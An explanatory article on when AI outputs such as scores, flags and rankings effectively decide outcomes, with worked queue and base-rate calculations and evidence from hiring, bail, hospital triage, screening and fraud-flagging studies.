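# When an AI tool's output becomes the decision: prioritising, flagging, filtering and denying claims

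## How an AI output travels through a workflow, and when it counts as the decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make choices about people, or to help someone else make them. Some of it is fully automatic, as when a spam filter moves a message out of the inbox before anyone looks at it. Some of it is partly automatic, as when a bank's software assesses a customer's credit and an employee then decides whether to lend. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), who gives both examples in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, argues that many of the risks of discrimination are alike in the two cases, because employees may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility. In *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, Britain's data protection regulator,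 the Information Commissioner's Office, says that partly automated recruitment methods can carry similar risks to fully automated ones, although meaningful human involvement may reduce them.

When the research firm Revealing Reality (2025) studied attitudes to automated hiring for the same regulator, participants often thought of a decision as either human or fully automated. The difficult cases are the mixed ones, where software produces an output about a person, an employee formally makes the final decision, and it is hard to tell which of them determined the outcome.

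An AI tool's *output* is the score, rank, flag, prediction or recommendation it produces about a case. The *developer* is the organisation that builds or sells the tool, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on people, such as an employer, insurer, hospital, shop or public agency. An *adverse decision* is any outcome that leaves the person worse off, including a refusal, rejection, suspension or harmful delay.

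### Four everyday uses

Prioritising means putting cases in order. For example, hospital software can alert doctors to the scans in a long waiting list that look urgent. The US federal regulation for such software (reproduced by FindLaw, 2025) bars it from removing any case from the reading queue and keeps ordinary care as the default for every patient.

Flagging means singling out a customer for attention. A supermarket camera photographs everyone who walks in. Software compares each face with those on a list of past offenders and alerts staff when it finds a similar one.

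Filtering means cutting a large group down to a small one. For example, an employer receives 800 applications for one post, software scores the CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 50.

Claims denial is an insurer's refusal to pay. For example, a doctor asks for twenty more days of nursing care for a patient, and an AI tool predicts that the patient will need twelve and recommends refusing the other eight. Many such requests are made under *prior authorisation*, the approval that an insurer must give before it will cover a treatment.

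### From data to appeal

The path is much the same whether a tool is used to prioritise, flag, filter or deny. Someone gathers data about a case, and the software turns the data into a score. A threshold or a rank turns the score into a category, which determines where the case goes next. A person may review the case before the outcome is decided. The person affected may or may not be told the outcome, and may be able to appeal. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes one complete path, for face recognition in some of the New Zealand group's supermarkets.

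The data come from cameras that capture every shopper who enters and from a watchlist that staff build using footage of earlier incidents, such as assaults, threats and thefts of high-value items. Two trained employees must confirm that a person meets the criteria before the store adds the face, so the store's staff decide who can trigger an alert. In other workflows, the developer makes the important choices earlier. Software that looks for "good" employees needs a definition of good, and Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether that is the employee who sells the most or the one who is never late. If poorer people live further from work and traffic delays them more often, a definition based on punctuality puts them at a disadvantage before the employer opens any applications. Organisations that start using AI rarely make all of these choices themselves.

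The tool then produces a score, which in the supermarkets measures how closely a face at the door resembles a face on the watchlist. The developer, an Australian company called Vix Vizion, owns the method for calculating it.

The *threshold* is the score at which the organisation starts treating a case differently. In New Zealand the deployer, Foodstuffs North Island, set it. An independent evaluator and the privacy regulator both recommended raising it from the original 90%. The regulator suggested 92.5%, and Foodstuffs chose 93%. A higher threshold produces fewer *false positives*, cases the tool wrongly flags, and more *false negatives*, cases it should flag but misses. The number of each kind of error also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the property the tool looks for. Suppose one shopper in 10,000 is on the watchlist, and the tool always catches that person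 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Out of 10,000 shoppers it will flag one correctly and about ten wrongly.

A ranking can act as a threshold even if nobody sets a cut-off score. If a recruiter has time to read only 50 CVs, applicants ranked below 50th are left out. Employers may not realise how much say they have in this. REC's *Automated sifting tools*, a guide from the British recruitment industry's trade body, advises them to discuss with the vendor how the software will score and prioritise CVs, and to decide how it will fit into their own decision process.

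Someone also has to choose which actions the tool can recommend. A prediction is an estimate, for instance that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a court date. A recommendation adds a judgement about what to do with that estimate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that many different recommendations are consistent with the same prediction, so choosing among them can amount to setting policy. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped its risk-assessment tool from recommending release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers could still order a release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule those orders.

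Routing is the easiest step to miss, because it determines which cases a person sees at all. In the supermarkets, no one sees a face that scores below 93%, and the system deletes the image within 60 seconds. Going unseen is good for those shoppers, but in the hiring example the unseen people are the 750 applicants whom the employer will turn down. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argued in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on European data protection law, that automation early in a process can foreclose later outcomes even when people are involved further on, and that attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2022, described the early sorting as taking place in largely invisible back-end systems.

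A case that gets through routing may reach a *reviewer*, the person who sees the output and can accept or reject it before it takes effect. The *override rate* is the share of outputs that reviewers reject. In the supermarkets, two trained employees must verify each match. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that almost 226 million face scans led to 1,742 alerts during the 2024 trial in 25 stores. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts and declined to confirm the other 31% or so, which suggests that they were examining the matches. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without examining the cases behind them. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

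Notice and appeal follow the outcome. The supermarket posts signs at its doors saying that face recognition is in use and why. Anyone can ask the store whether they are on a watchlist. To be removed, a person emails a request giving the store, the date and time of the incident, what happened and the reasons for removal. Staff then have discretion to agree "in limited circumstances". The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed adverse decisions that the organisation reverses, so it measures corrections only among people who appeal.

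At each step it is worth asking what happens if nobody does anything, because the answer differs sharply between uses.

| Use | Where the cut falls | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising scans | The score that triggers an alert | A doctor reads the scan in its ordinary turn |
| Flagging shoppers | A 93% match, in the New Zealand stores | Staff leave the shopper alone |
| Filtering applicants | A minimum score, or the number of CVs a recruiter will read | The application goes unread and fails |
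| Denying claims | A predicted need, or a rule on what the policy covers | Depends on the design: the claim waits, or the refusal goes out |

### Changing only the output

An output is a *de facto decision* when it settles the outcome in practice, whoever formally decides. The test is whether the outcome would change if the output were different and everything else about the case stayed the same. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant who scored 60. The score was the de facto decision if the same applicant would have got an interview with a score of 80, but not if the recruiter would have rejected them at 80 too.

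McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) formalise this idea in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. In their example, a hiring manager could receive any of three messages about the same applicant: hire, do not hire, or no recommendation. The manager has a potential decision under each. A manager who would make the same decision under all three *ignores* the tool in that case, and one who would hire on a "hire" message and reject on a "do not hire" message *complies*. In principle, a manager could also always do the opposite of the advice, or switch to the same decision whenever there is advice, whichever way it points. McLaughlin and Spiess exclude both patterns by assuming that a recommendation can only push a person towards the recommended action.

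Across many cases, the *influence of the output* is how much the chance of an adverse decision changes when the output alone changes:

**Influence = P(adverse | output set to adverse) − P(adverse | output set to favourable)**

A case contributes 0 to this difference if the reviewer ignores the tool and 1 if the reviewer complies. So under McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption, the influence is the share of cases in which the reviewer complies. An influence of 0 means the tool doesn't affect who gets refused, and 1 means it settles every case. A minimum score that rejects applicants automatically has an influence of 1 by construction. The scale has no natural threshold above which an output becomes "the decision" for a whole workflow, and statutes set their own criteria.

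Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 100 claims and reviewers confirm 97, an override rate of 3%. We would need to know what the reviewers would have decided without the software before an insurer could cite this rate as proof that the software is accurate, or a patient's lawyer could cite it as proof that nobody checks it. The two invented teams below have the same override rate, and each handles 100 claims of the same kind.

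| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when the output is "refuse" | 97 | 97 |
| Refusals with no output | 95 | 40 |
| Refusals when the output is "pay" | 93 | 10 |
| Influence of the output | 0.04 | 0.87 |

Without the tool, Team A would have refused 95 of the claims, so the tool added two refusals. Team B would have refused 40 and paid 60, but the tool's recommendation led it to refuse 57 of those 60.

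The row for "pay" matters as well as the row for no output. A third team might refuse 95 claims unaided and 97 when the output is "refuse", but only 20 when the output is "pay". With its present settings, the tool hardly changes what happens to these claimants. Its influence is still 0.77, so whoever adjusts the settings could change most of the outcomes.

Agreement figures cannot separate Team A from Team B. Researchers who study reliance on AI have the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice. Laboratory studies usually address this by asking people for their own decision first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Of the studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 90% worked mainly in this way, which lets researchers count how often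 people switch as well as how often they agree. In a claims department, this method takes a lot of staff time because reviewers have to work through every case before seeing the output.

Another method is to withhold the output from some cases at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge there chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. A tool recommends one or the other, using scores based on criminal history and age. The researchers had the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of cases where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore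 raised agreement by less than six percentage points, though someone who knew only the 75.5% figure might have credited the tool with three-quarters of the decisions.

The same trial shows why the formula above includes the words "set to". When the judge could see the recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail in 52% of the cases where the tool recommended it and in 11% of the cases where the tool recommended a signature bond, a gap of about 40 points. When the judge couldn't see it, the rates were 43% and 15%, which is still a gap of 28 points, presumably because the judge and the tool relied on many of the same facts. Only about 12 of the 40 points therefore came from showing the judge the output. Outsiders can often only compare people with bad scores to people with good scores, and that comparison mixes the tool's influence with real differences between the cases.

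Withholding the AI's advice from some people also allows a finer estimate of how often people accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates this by dividing the change that the advice produced by the room for change, meaning the share of people who disagreed with the AI without having seen its advice. This gives 57 out of 60, or 95%, for Team B and 2 out of 5, or 40%, for Team A. A rough version of this calculation for Dane County gives about 15% in cases where the tool recommended cash bail, so the judge was not simply approving the tool's recommendations.

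Judges in Kentucky already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The way the predictions were calculated did not change, and high-risk cases got no such recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that rise may have come from the policy also requiring judges to consider the predictions, which some had not been doing. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in decisions without money bail, among cases near the cut-off, to the recommendation itself. Albright's preferred explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if the release goes wrong.

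Influence is not the same as harm, and in Kentucky it favoured the defendants. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 child-protection cases. Children had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when workers had access to an algorithm than when workers handled the cases alone. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care or services, changed little for the others, and received fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials also show that influence can be measured in a live service where the stakes are high.

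McLaughlin and Spiess stress that people's response to one recommendation depends on the whole pattern of recommendations. A manager interprets "hire" differently when a tool recommends everybody than when it recommends only a few, so a measurement of the tool's influence holds only for the deployer's settings at the time. McLaughlin and Spiess's yes-or-no model also leaves out effort and timing. For a queue, the outcome to measure is the delay.

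### Gates and switches

Organisations usually answer worries about an AI tool's influence by pointing to a person in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Kevin Baum and Johann Laux sort such people by what would happen without them. A person has a *constitutive* role, or is a "gate", when the process cannot produce an outcome without that person's contribution. A person has a *corrective* role, or is a "switch", when the process produces outcomes by default and the person stands outside it, able to stop or change them.

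One insurer might require a doctor to sign every refusal, while another sends refusals out after 48 hours unless a doctor objects. The doctors might have identical information, but if neither gets to a case, the first insurer's patient waits and the second insurer's patient is refused. Baum and Laux argue that the human role differs in kind between approval and veto. An influential older scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring levels, as though a veto merely gave the machine a little more authority.

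Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as constitutive however routine it has become. If a letter cannot go out until a doctor clicks "approve", the doctor is a necessary cause of the letter. But whether the letter refuses or pays the claim can still depend entirely on the software. If a doctor clicks "approve" on every recommendation, to refuse or to pay, no outcome occurs without the doctor, yet the influence of the output is 1. The company can truthfully state that a doctor approved each refusal, even though the output was the de facto decision each time.

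For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, who can consciously monitor the process, and who can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. The clicking doctor has a place in the chain but may have no preparation, no time and no view of the patient's file. A supervisor who handles no individual cases may protect patients better, given the information and the authority to halt the process. But a supervisor who audits refusals once a month can change the settings for future claims but can't stop refusals that have already taken effect.

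Often the only plausible overseer is the employee who already works at the point where cases are let through or stopped. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to step back from it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to flag disagreements between the employee's judgement and an independent benchmark.

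Whether a person is a gate or a switch also depends on the process in question. The recruiter with 800 applications is a gate for invitations, because no one gets an interview without the recruiter's approval. For the 750 applicants below the cut, the recruiter is not a gate, and is a switch only if someone goes back to look at the rejected pile. Binns and Veale also list this complication, noting that a process can have adequate human input overall while some of the people it assesses get none. An employer who says a human makes every hiring decision may therefore be wrong about most of the people it turns down, even if the claim is true of everyone it hires.

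## Prioritisation: how a place in a queue becomes an outcome

A queue differs from a cut-off score because staff are supposed to reach everyone in it eventually. An AI tool that sets only the order of work therefore leaves the decision to whoever handles the case, provided staff have plenty of time. When they are short of time, the order determines how long each person waits, and the people at the end may get nothing.

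Researchers have measured this most closely in hospitals, where staff have long sorted patients by urgency, a practice called triage. Some hospital tools move flagged images to the front of the queue, while others only flag them. According to the regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags chest X-rays that show possible signs of a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs but doesn't reorder the queue, so the radiologist still chooses which image to open next.

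In both designs, staff check for the tool's two kinds of error at different times. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan and finds nothing wrong has corrected a false positive within minutes. Nobody checks an unflagged scan until its turn in the queue, so a false negative goes uncorrected at least until then.

### One reader and two kinds of case

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that take ten minutes each on average, and about five scans arrive at random each hour. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The radiologist is busy for about 50 minutes of each hour, but a queue still forms because scans sometimes arrive in bunches and some take far longer than ten minutes. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, the average wait is 50 minutes.

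Now suppose software marks a fifth of the scans as urgent. After finishing each scan, the radiologist takes the next urgent one if there is one. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, set out the formulas for queues of this kind. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. With one reader and the same average reading time for every scan, the formulas reduce to these:

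**Average wait with no tool = ρS ÷ (1 − ρ)**

**Average wait for marked cases = ρS ÷ (1 − u)**

**Average wait for all other cases = ρS ÷ [(1 − u) × (1 − ρ)]**

Here S is the average reading time, ρ is the share of time the reader is busy, and u is the share of time the reader spends on marked cases. In the example, S is 10 minutes, ρ is 5/6 and u is 1/6.

The term ρS, about 8.3 minutes, is the average time a newly arrived scan waits for the reader to finish the current one. Dividing by (1 − u) accounts for the marked scans already waiting. Unmarked scans wait for everything ahead of them and for marked scans that arrive later and overtake them, so their formula has both divisors.

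The marked cases wait 10 minutes on average and the others wait 60. The average over all cases is still 50 minutes, since a fifth of 10 plus four-fifths of 60 is 50. The software shortens the average wait by 40 minutes for marked cases and lengthens it by 10 minutes for the others, without giving the radiologist any more reading time. If the radiologist instead breaks off to read each urgent scan as it arrives, the average waits are 2 minutes and 62 minutes, and the overall average is again 50.

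This trade-off is worthwhile if the marking is accurate. Suppose the tool catches nine out of ten truly urgent cases while marking a fifth of all scans. Urgent patients then wait 15 minutes on average instead of 50. But the one in ten whose scans the tool misses wait 60 minutes, ten minutes longer than they would without the tool. A hospital that reports only the average for all urgent patients will show a large improvement without showing that some of them wait longer.

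The size of the bargain depends on how busy the reader is.

| Scans per hour | No tool | Marked urgent | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes | 11 minutes | 135 minutes |

At three scans an hour, the software makes little difference to any patient's wait. At five and a half, a patient it flags waits over an hour and a half less, while a patient it misses waits 25 minutes longer. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), an earlier FDA study, also found triage software most effective in busy, short-staffed departments, which are also where missed patients are delayed the most.

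Prioritising works less well when the software marks too many cases. If the software in the example marks half of the scans, those scans wait 14 minutes and the rest wait 86. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated stroke service, where software checked scans for a blocked artery in the brain. Patients with a blockage saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without one. Beyond that point they saved less time. Meanwhile, the delay for patients with a bleed on the brain, which the software did not check for, grew from under 15 minutes to about 50.

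In another simulation, the hospital had patients with three urgent conditions but tools for only two. The researchers ranked the condition without a tool, a type of bleed called a subarachnoid haemorrhage, as the second most urgent. Its patients still waited behind those with the third most urgent condition, because that one had a tool. Some haemorrhage patients moved up when the tool for the other type of bleed flagged their scans by mistake. So the order depended on which tools the hospital had installed as well as how ill people were. Mastrianni and colleagues have not yet tested the several-tool version against hospital records, though the earlier one-tool version was tested this way.

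### When nobody reaches the bottom

The formulas hold only if the radiologist can keep up. At ten minutes a scan, the radiologist can read six an hour, so if seven arrive each hour, the backlog grows by one scan an hour. Without the software, everyone's wait grows, and the department will soon hear complaints. With it, the marked patients still wait only about 13 minutes, while the other patients' waits keep growing.

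A tool that ranks every scan by score, instead of sorting them into two groups, concentrates the shortage further among the lowest-scored scans. The radiologist reads the top six of every seven scans and never reaches the seventh. If arrivals rise to eight an hour, the bottom quarter goes unread. The ranking again acts as a threshold, which moves when more scans arrive or a colleague is off sick.

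In this situation, ranking patients at the bottom of the queue has the same effect as refusing them, because their scans are never read, although nobody turns them down. The output has its greatest influence here, since a higher score would have put the same scan in front of a radiologist. The override rate does not capture this effect because it covers only outputs that a reviewer saw.

Real queues seldom grow for ever, because clinics close and people give up. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) counted 174,648 visits to three US emergency departments. In 3,925 of them, or 2.2%, the patient left before staff had decided what should happen next. They excluded those visits from their analysis, as studies of waiting times often must, but one way a low place in a queue can become an outcome is that the patient leaves.

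A deployer can prevent a ranking from turning into a refusal by guaranteeing a maximum wait, after which any case goes to the front. It can also have staff read a random sample from the bottom of the list to estimate how many urgent cases the tool is missing. Both measures leave staff less time to read the cases at the top. The same trade-off applies to a recruiter with a ranked list of applicants, and to an insurer that uses predictions to schedule its reviews of patients' care.

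### Chest X-rays: quicker reports, no quicker diagnoses

A shorter wait in one queue helps a patient only if the next queue moves too. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised test of this, the LungIMPACT trial. The trial took place in five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, software sent an alert to the radiology worklist for every X-ray it classed as abnormal, so that staff could report on it immediately, and on the other days it sent no alerts. Staff could see the software's marks on the images in both groups, so the trial isolated the effect of the ordering.

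The alerts cut the median time to a radiology report from 47 hours to 34, but did not speed up the later steps. The median time from X-ray to a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days in both groups. For the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Treatment started no earlier with the alerts, and the cancers were at similar stages in both groups.

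Thirteen hours is little more than 1% of 46 days, so even if all the time saved had carried through to diagnosis, the effect would have been hard to detect. The statistical margin runs from diagnoses about 17% quicker to 16% slower, roughly a week either way, so a modest gain is possible but a large one is unlikely. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next."

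An earlier trial by members of the same team supports that explanation. A radiographer reported on each X-ray immediately, and patients with suspicious results went directly to a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That service removed the wait for a CT scan, whereas the software in LungIMPACT only changed the order of X-rays waiting to be reported. Just 172 patients in LungIMPACT had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI on X-rays in this setting should not use it to reorder the queue.

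The trial also shows how long a patient can wait after a reassuring result. Where the software and the radiologist had both called the X-ray abnormal, cancer patients waited a median of 38 days for a diagnosis. Where both had called it normal, the median was 177 days, among 33 patients. The queue order did not cause that gap. Some lung cancers don't show on an X-ray, and UCLH says X-rays detect only about four in five. But once both had called an image normal, nothing in the system sped up the patient's diagnosis.

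Another 53 cancer patients had an X-ray that the software flagged and the radiologist reported as normal. They waited a median of 106 days. Some of them might have had an earlier diagnosis if a second person had looked at the X-ray. Radiologists would still be wrong to follow the software every time, because expert reviewers found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed.

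### Mammograms: using a score to allot the second reader

Sweden tested that kind of arrangement in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, called MASAI, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results.

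The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual double reading. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the healthy women in both. The main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next appointment or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the other group.

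The 12% difference is not statistically significant, but the trial's purpose was to show that the rate of interval cancers was not more than 20% higher with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the system passed, though the upper end is close to the 20% limit.

An earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), found a 44.2% cut in reading workload. Since each scan would otherwise be read twice, this implies that only a little over one scan in ten went to a second radiologist. The analysis also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other group. The researchers had also checked safety after the first 80,033 women and found that cancer detection had not declined, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

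This is the best evidence that handing a triage step to software can help patients, and the study's design helps explain why. A radiologist read every scan as part of the ordinary programme, including any cancers the software scored low. A low score removed only the second reading, and most of the scans affected were normal. A department that used the same scores to leave the lowest-ranked scans unread would save more time, but the Swedish results don't show how much harm that would do.

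Two limits matter for anyone copying the system. The software both assigned the readers and helped them find cancers, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the routing from that of the marks on the image. Scores also depend on the software version. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in Sweden with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader with either version, although some of their cancers may not have been visible at the time.

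Besides the Swedish trial, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence* found only two prospective trials that compared AI-supported reading with standard care. In one, the software replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other it assisted a single reader. The review combined the results of all three but advised against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions.

### Emergency departments

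In an emergency department, a nurse usually sorts patients on arrival, often into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risks of needing critical care, needing emergency surgery and being admitted to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 based on thresholds for the first two risks, and uses the risk of admission to separate levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can choose a different level.

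Patients in the middle levels tend to wait longest here, because staff see the most urgent patients immediately and often send levels 4 and 5 to a fast track that treats people quickly without a bed. A less urgent level therefore does not always mean a longer wait. After the tool arrived, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay dropped from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space.

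So the tool seems to have helped mainly by moving people out of the slowest queue. The evidence is weaker than that from the two screening and X-ray trials, because it compares the months before the tool was introduced with the months after. The hospitals introduced it between 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital. Some of the researchers work for Danaher Diagnostics, a medical testing company. The analysis is economic and does not test whether any of the people moved to a lower level came to harm as a result, which is the outcome to watch when a tool moves so many patients down the scale.

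*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study of one Istanbul hospital, reports far larger benefits. It compared the AI tool Infermedica with two standard triage methods, using 6,000 patients for each over 23 days. Complications occurred in 4.4% of the AI group and 10.3% of the group sorted by the Manchester system, a common European method. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower in the AI group. That is hard to believe of a sorting tool, particularly because the study excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment. Boğa cautions that the study cannot firmly establish cause.

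Good trials are scarce in this area. In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) searched six databases and found eight studies published from 2014 to 2024 that applied AI to emergency triage and reported effects on workload, safety or triage performance.

### Sepsis alerts

Predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one case where a score has failed to direct attention usefully. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would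 have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Each false alarm takes time a nurse could have spent on other patients, including those with no alert.

Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested the original kind of model and found that 62% of the time, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. When the study left out scores produced after clinicians had already recognised the sepsis, the figure fell to 47%. The model had been relying on signs that staff already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and an alert based on those signs cannot bring anyone to the bedside sooner.

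Other sepsis tools have looked better. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers a system called TREWS in five US hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool had flagged before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not assign quick responses at random, and a ward that answers alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways. Still, the comparison fits the queue model, in which a flag helps only if somebody is free to act on it.

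### What US regulators require

The FDA authorised the first triage software for medical images in 2018, a Viz.ai product that alerts specialists to a possible stroke. The agency then wrote the rule that keeps every case in the reading queue, published in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The software also may not point the radiologist to a particular place in the image. Under FDA's *Product Classification* for one type of these devices, the software gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage and notification.

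Developers have to test the software and show that it provides effective triage, for example by getting prioritised images reviewed sooner. The test cases must include enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the intended patients, the training users need, the test results and the situations where the software may fail. By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 devices of this kind, according to Mastrianni and colleagues.

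In 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let some developers skip this review for new radiology products, including triage software. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the company had argued that radiologists would readily notice any change that made the software less safe. The agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. This objection is even stronger for triage, because the radiologist has not yet opened the scans that the software failed to flag.

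In the 2020 rule, FDA lists among the risks that flagging some patients can delay others, and relies on the testing and labelling requirements to control this. But its example of effective triage is a shorter wait for the prioritised images, and none of the requirements mentions measuring the wait for the rest. The ban on removing cases from the queue doesn't limit how long a scan can stay there. A hospital that wants to know how much longer its unflagged patients are waiting has to measure it.

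## Flagging: how a warning about a customer becomes a penalty

A low place in a queue harms people by making them wait, while a flag harms them through what is done in response, such as following them round a shop, freezing their bank account or stopping their benefits. The deployer usually writes the rule for how staff or software should respond to a score.

Deployers can investigate an alert before or after penalising the customer. In a *check-first* workflow, the customer carries on as normal while a reviewer looks into the alert, and is penalised only if the reviewer finds grounds. In an *act-first* workflow, the alert triggers the freeze, ejection or suspension before any investigation, and the penalty stays in place if nobody reviews the case.

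The order of checking and acting also determines who bears the harm from mistakes. A deployer that checks first pays for the staff time and for any fraud that continues in the meantime. If it acts first, most of the harm from a false positive falls on the honest customer, who goes without money or work until somebody clears the flag. The deployer also has less reason to hurry, because its own losses have stopped.

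### Why most flagged customers are honest

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 customers are committing fraud. Its software catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers, so it flags 900 fraudsters and 9,990 honest customers.

**Share of flagged customers who are guilty = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%**

The software correctly clears 99% of honest customers, yet about 11 of every 12 people it flags have done nothing wrong. Honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If fraud were ten times as common and the software equally good, it would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 9,900 honest customers in every million, and nearly half of the flags would be right.

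The New Zealand supermarket trial shows the same effect with a far more precise tool. Even if every alert that staff declined to confirm was wrong, the tool wrongly flagged only about one in 423,000 scans. Those alerts still made up almost a third of all alerts, because people on the watchlist rarely entered the stores.

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. In the table below, the middle row is the bank's current setting and the other two are invented alternatives.

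| Setting | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 97%, wrongly flags 5% | 970 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Present: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |

Moving from the strict setting to the present one catches 200 more fraudsters and flags 8,991 more honest customers, about 45 for each extra fraudster. Moving from the present setting to the loose one flags about 570 more honest customers for each extra fraudster. The right setting depends on what happens to people after they are flagged. A setting that is reasonable when a flag leads to a quiet check may be indefensible when it leads to an automatic freeze.

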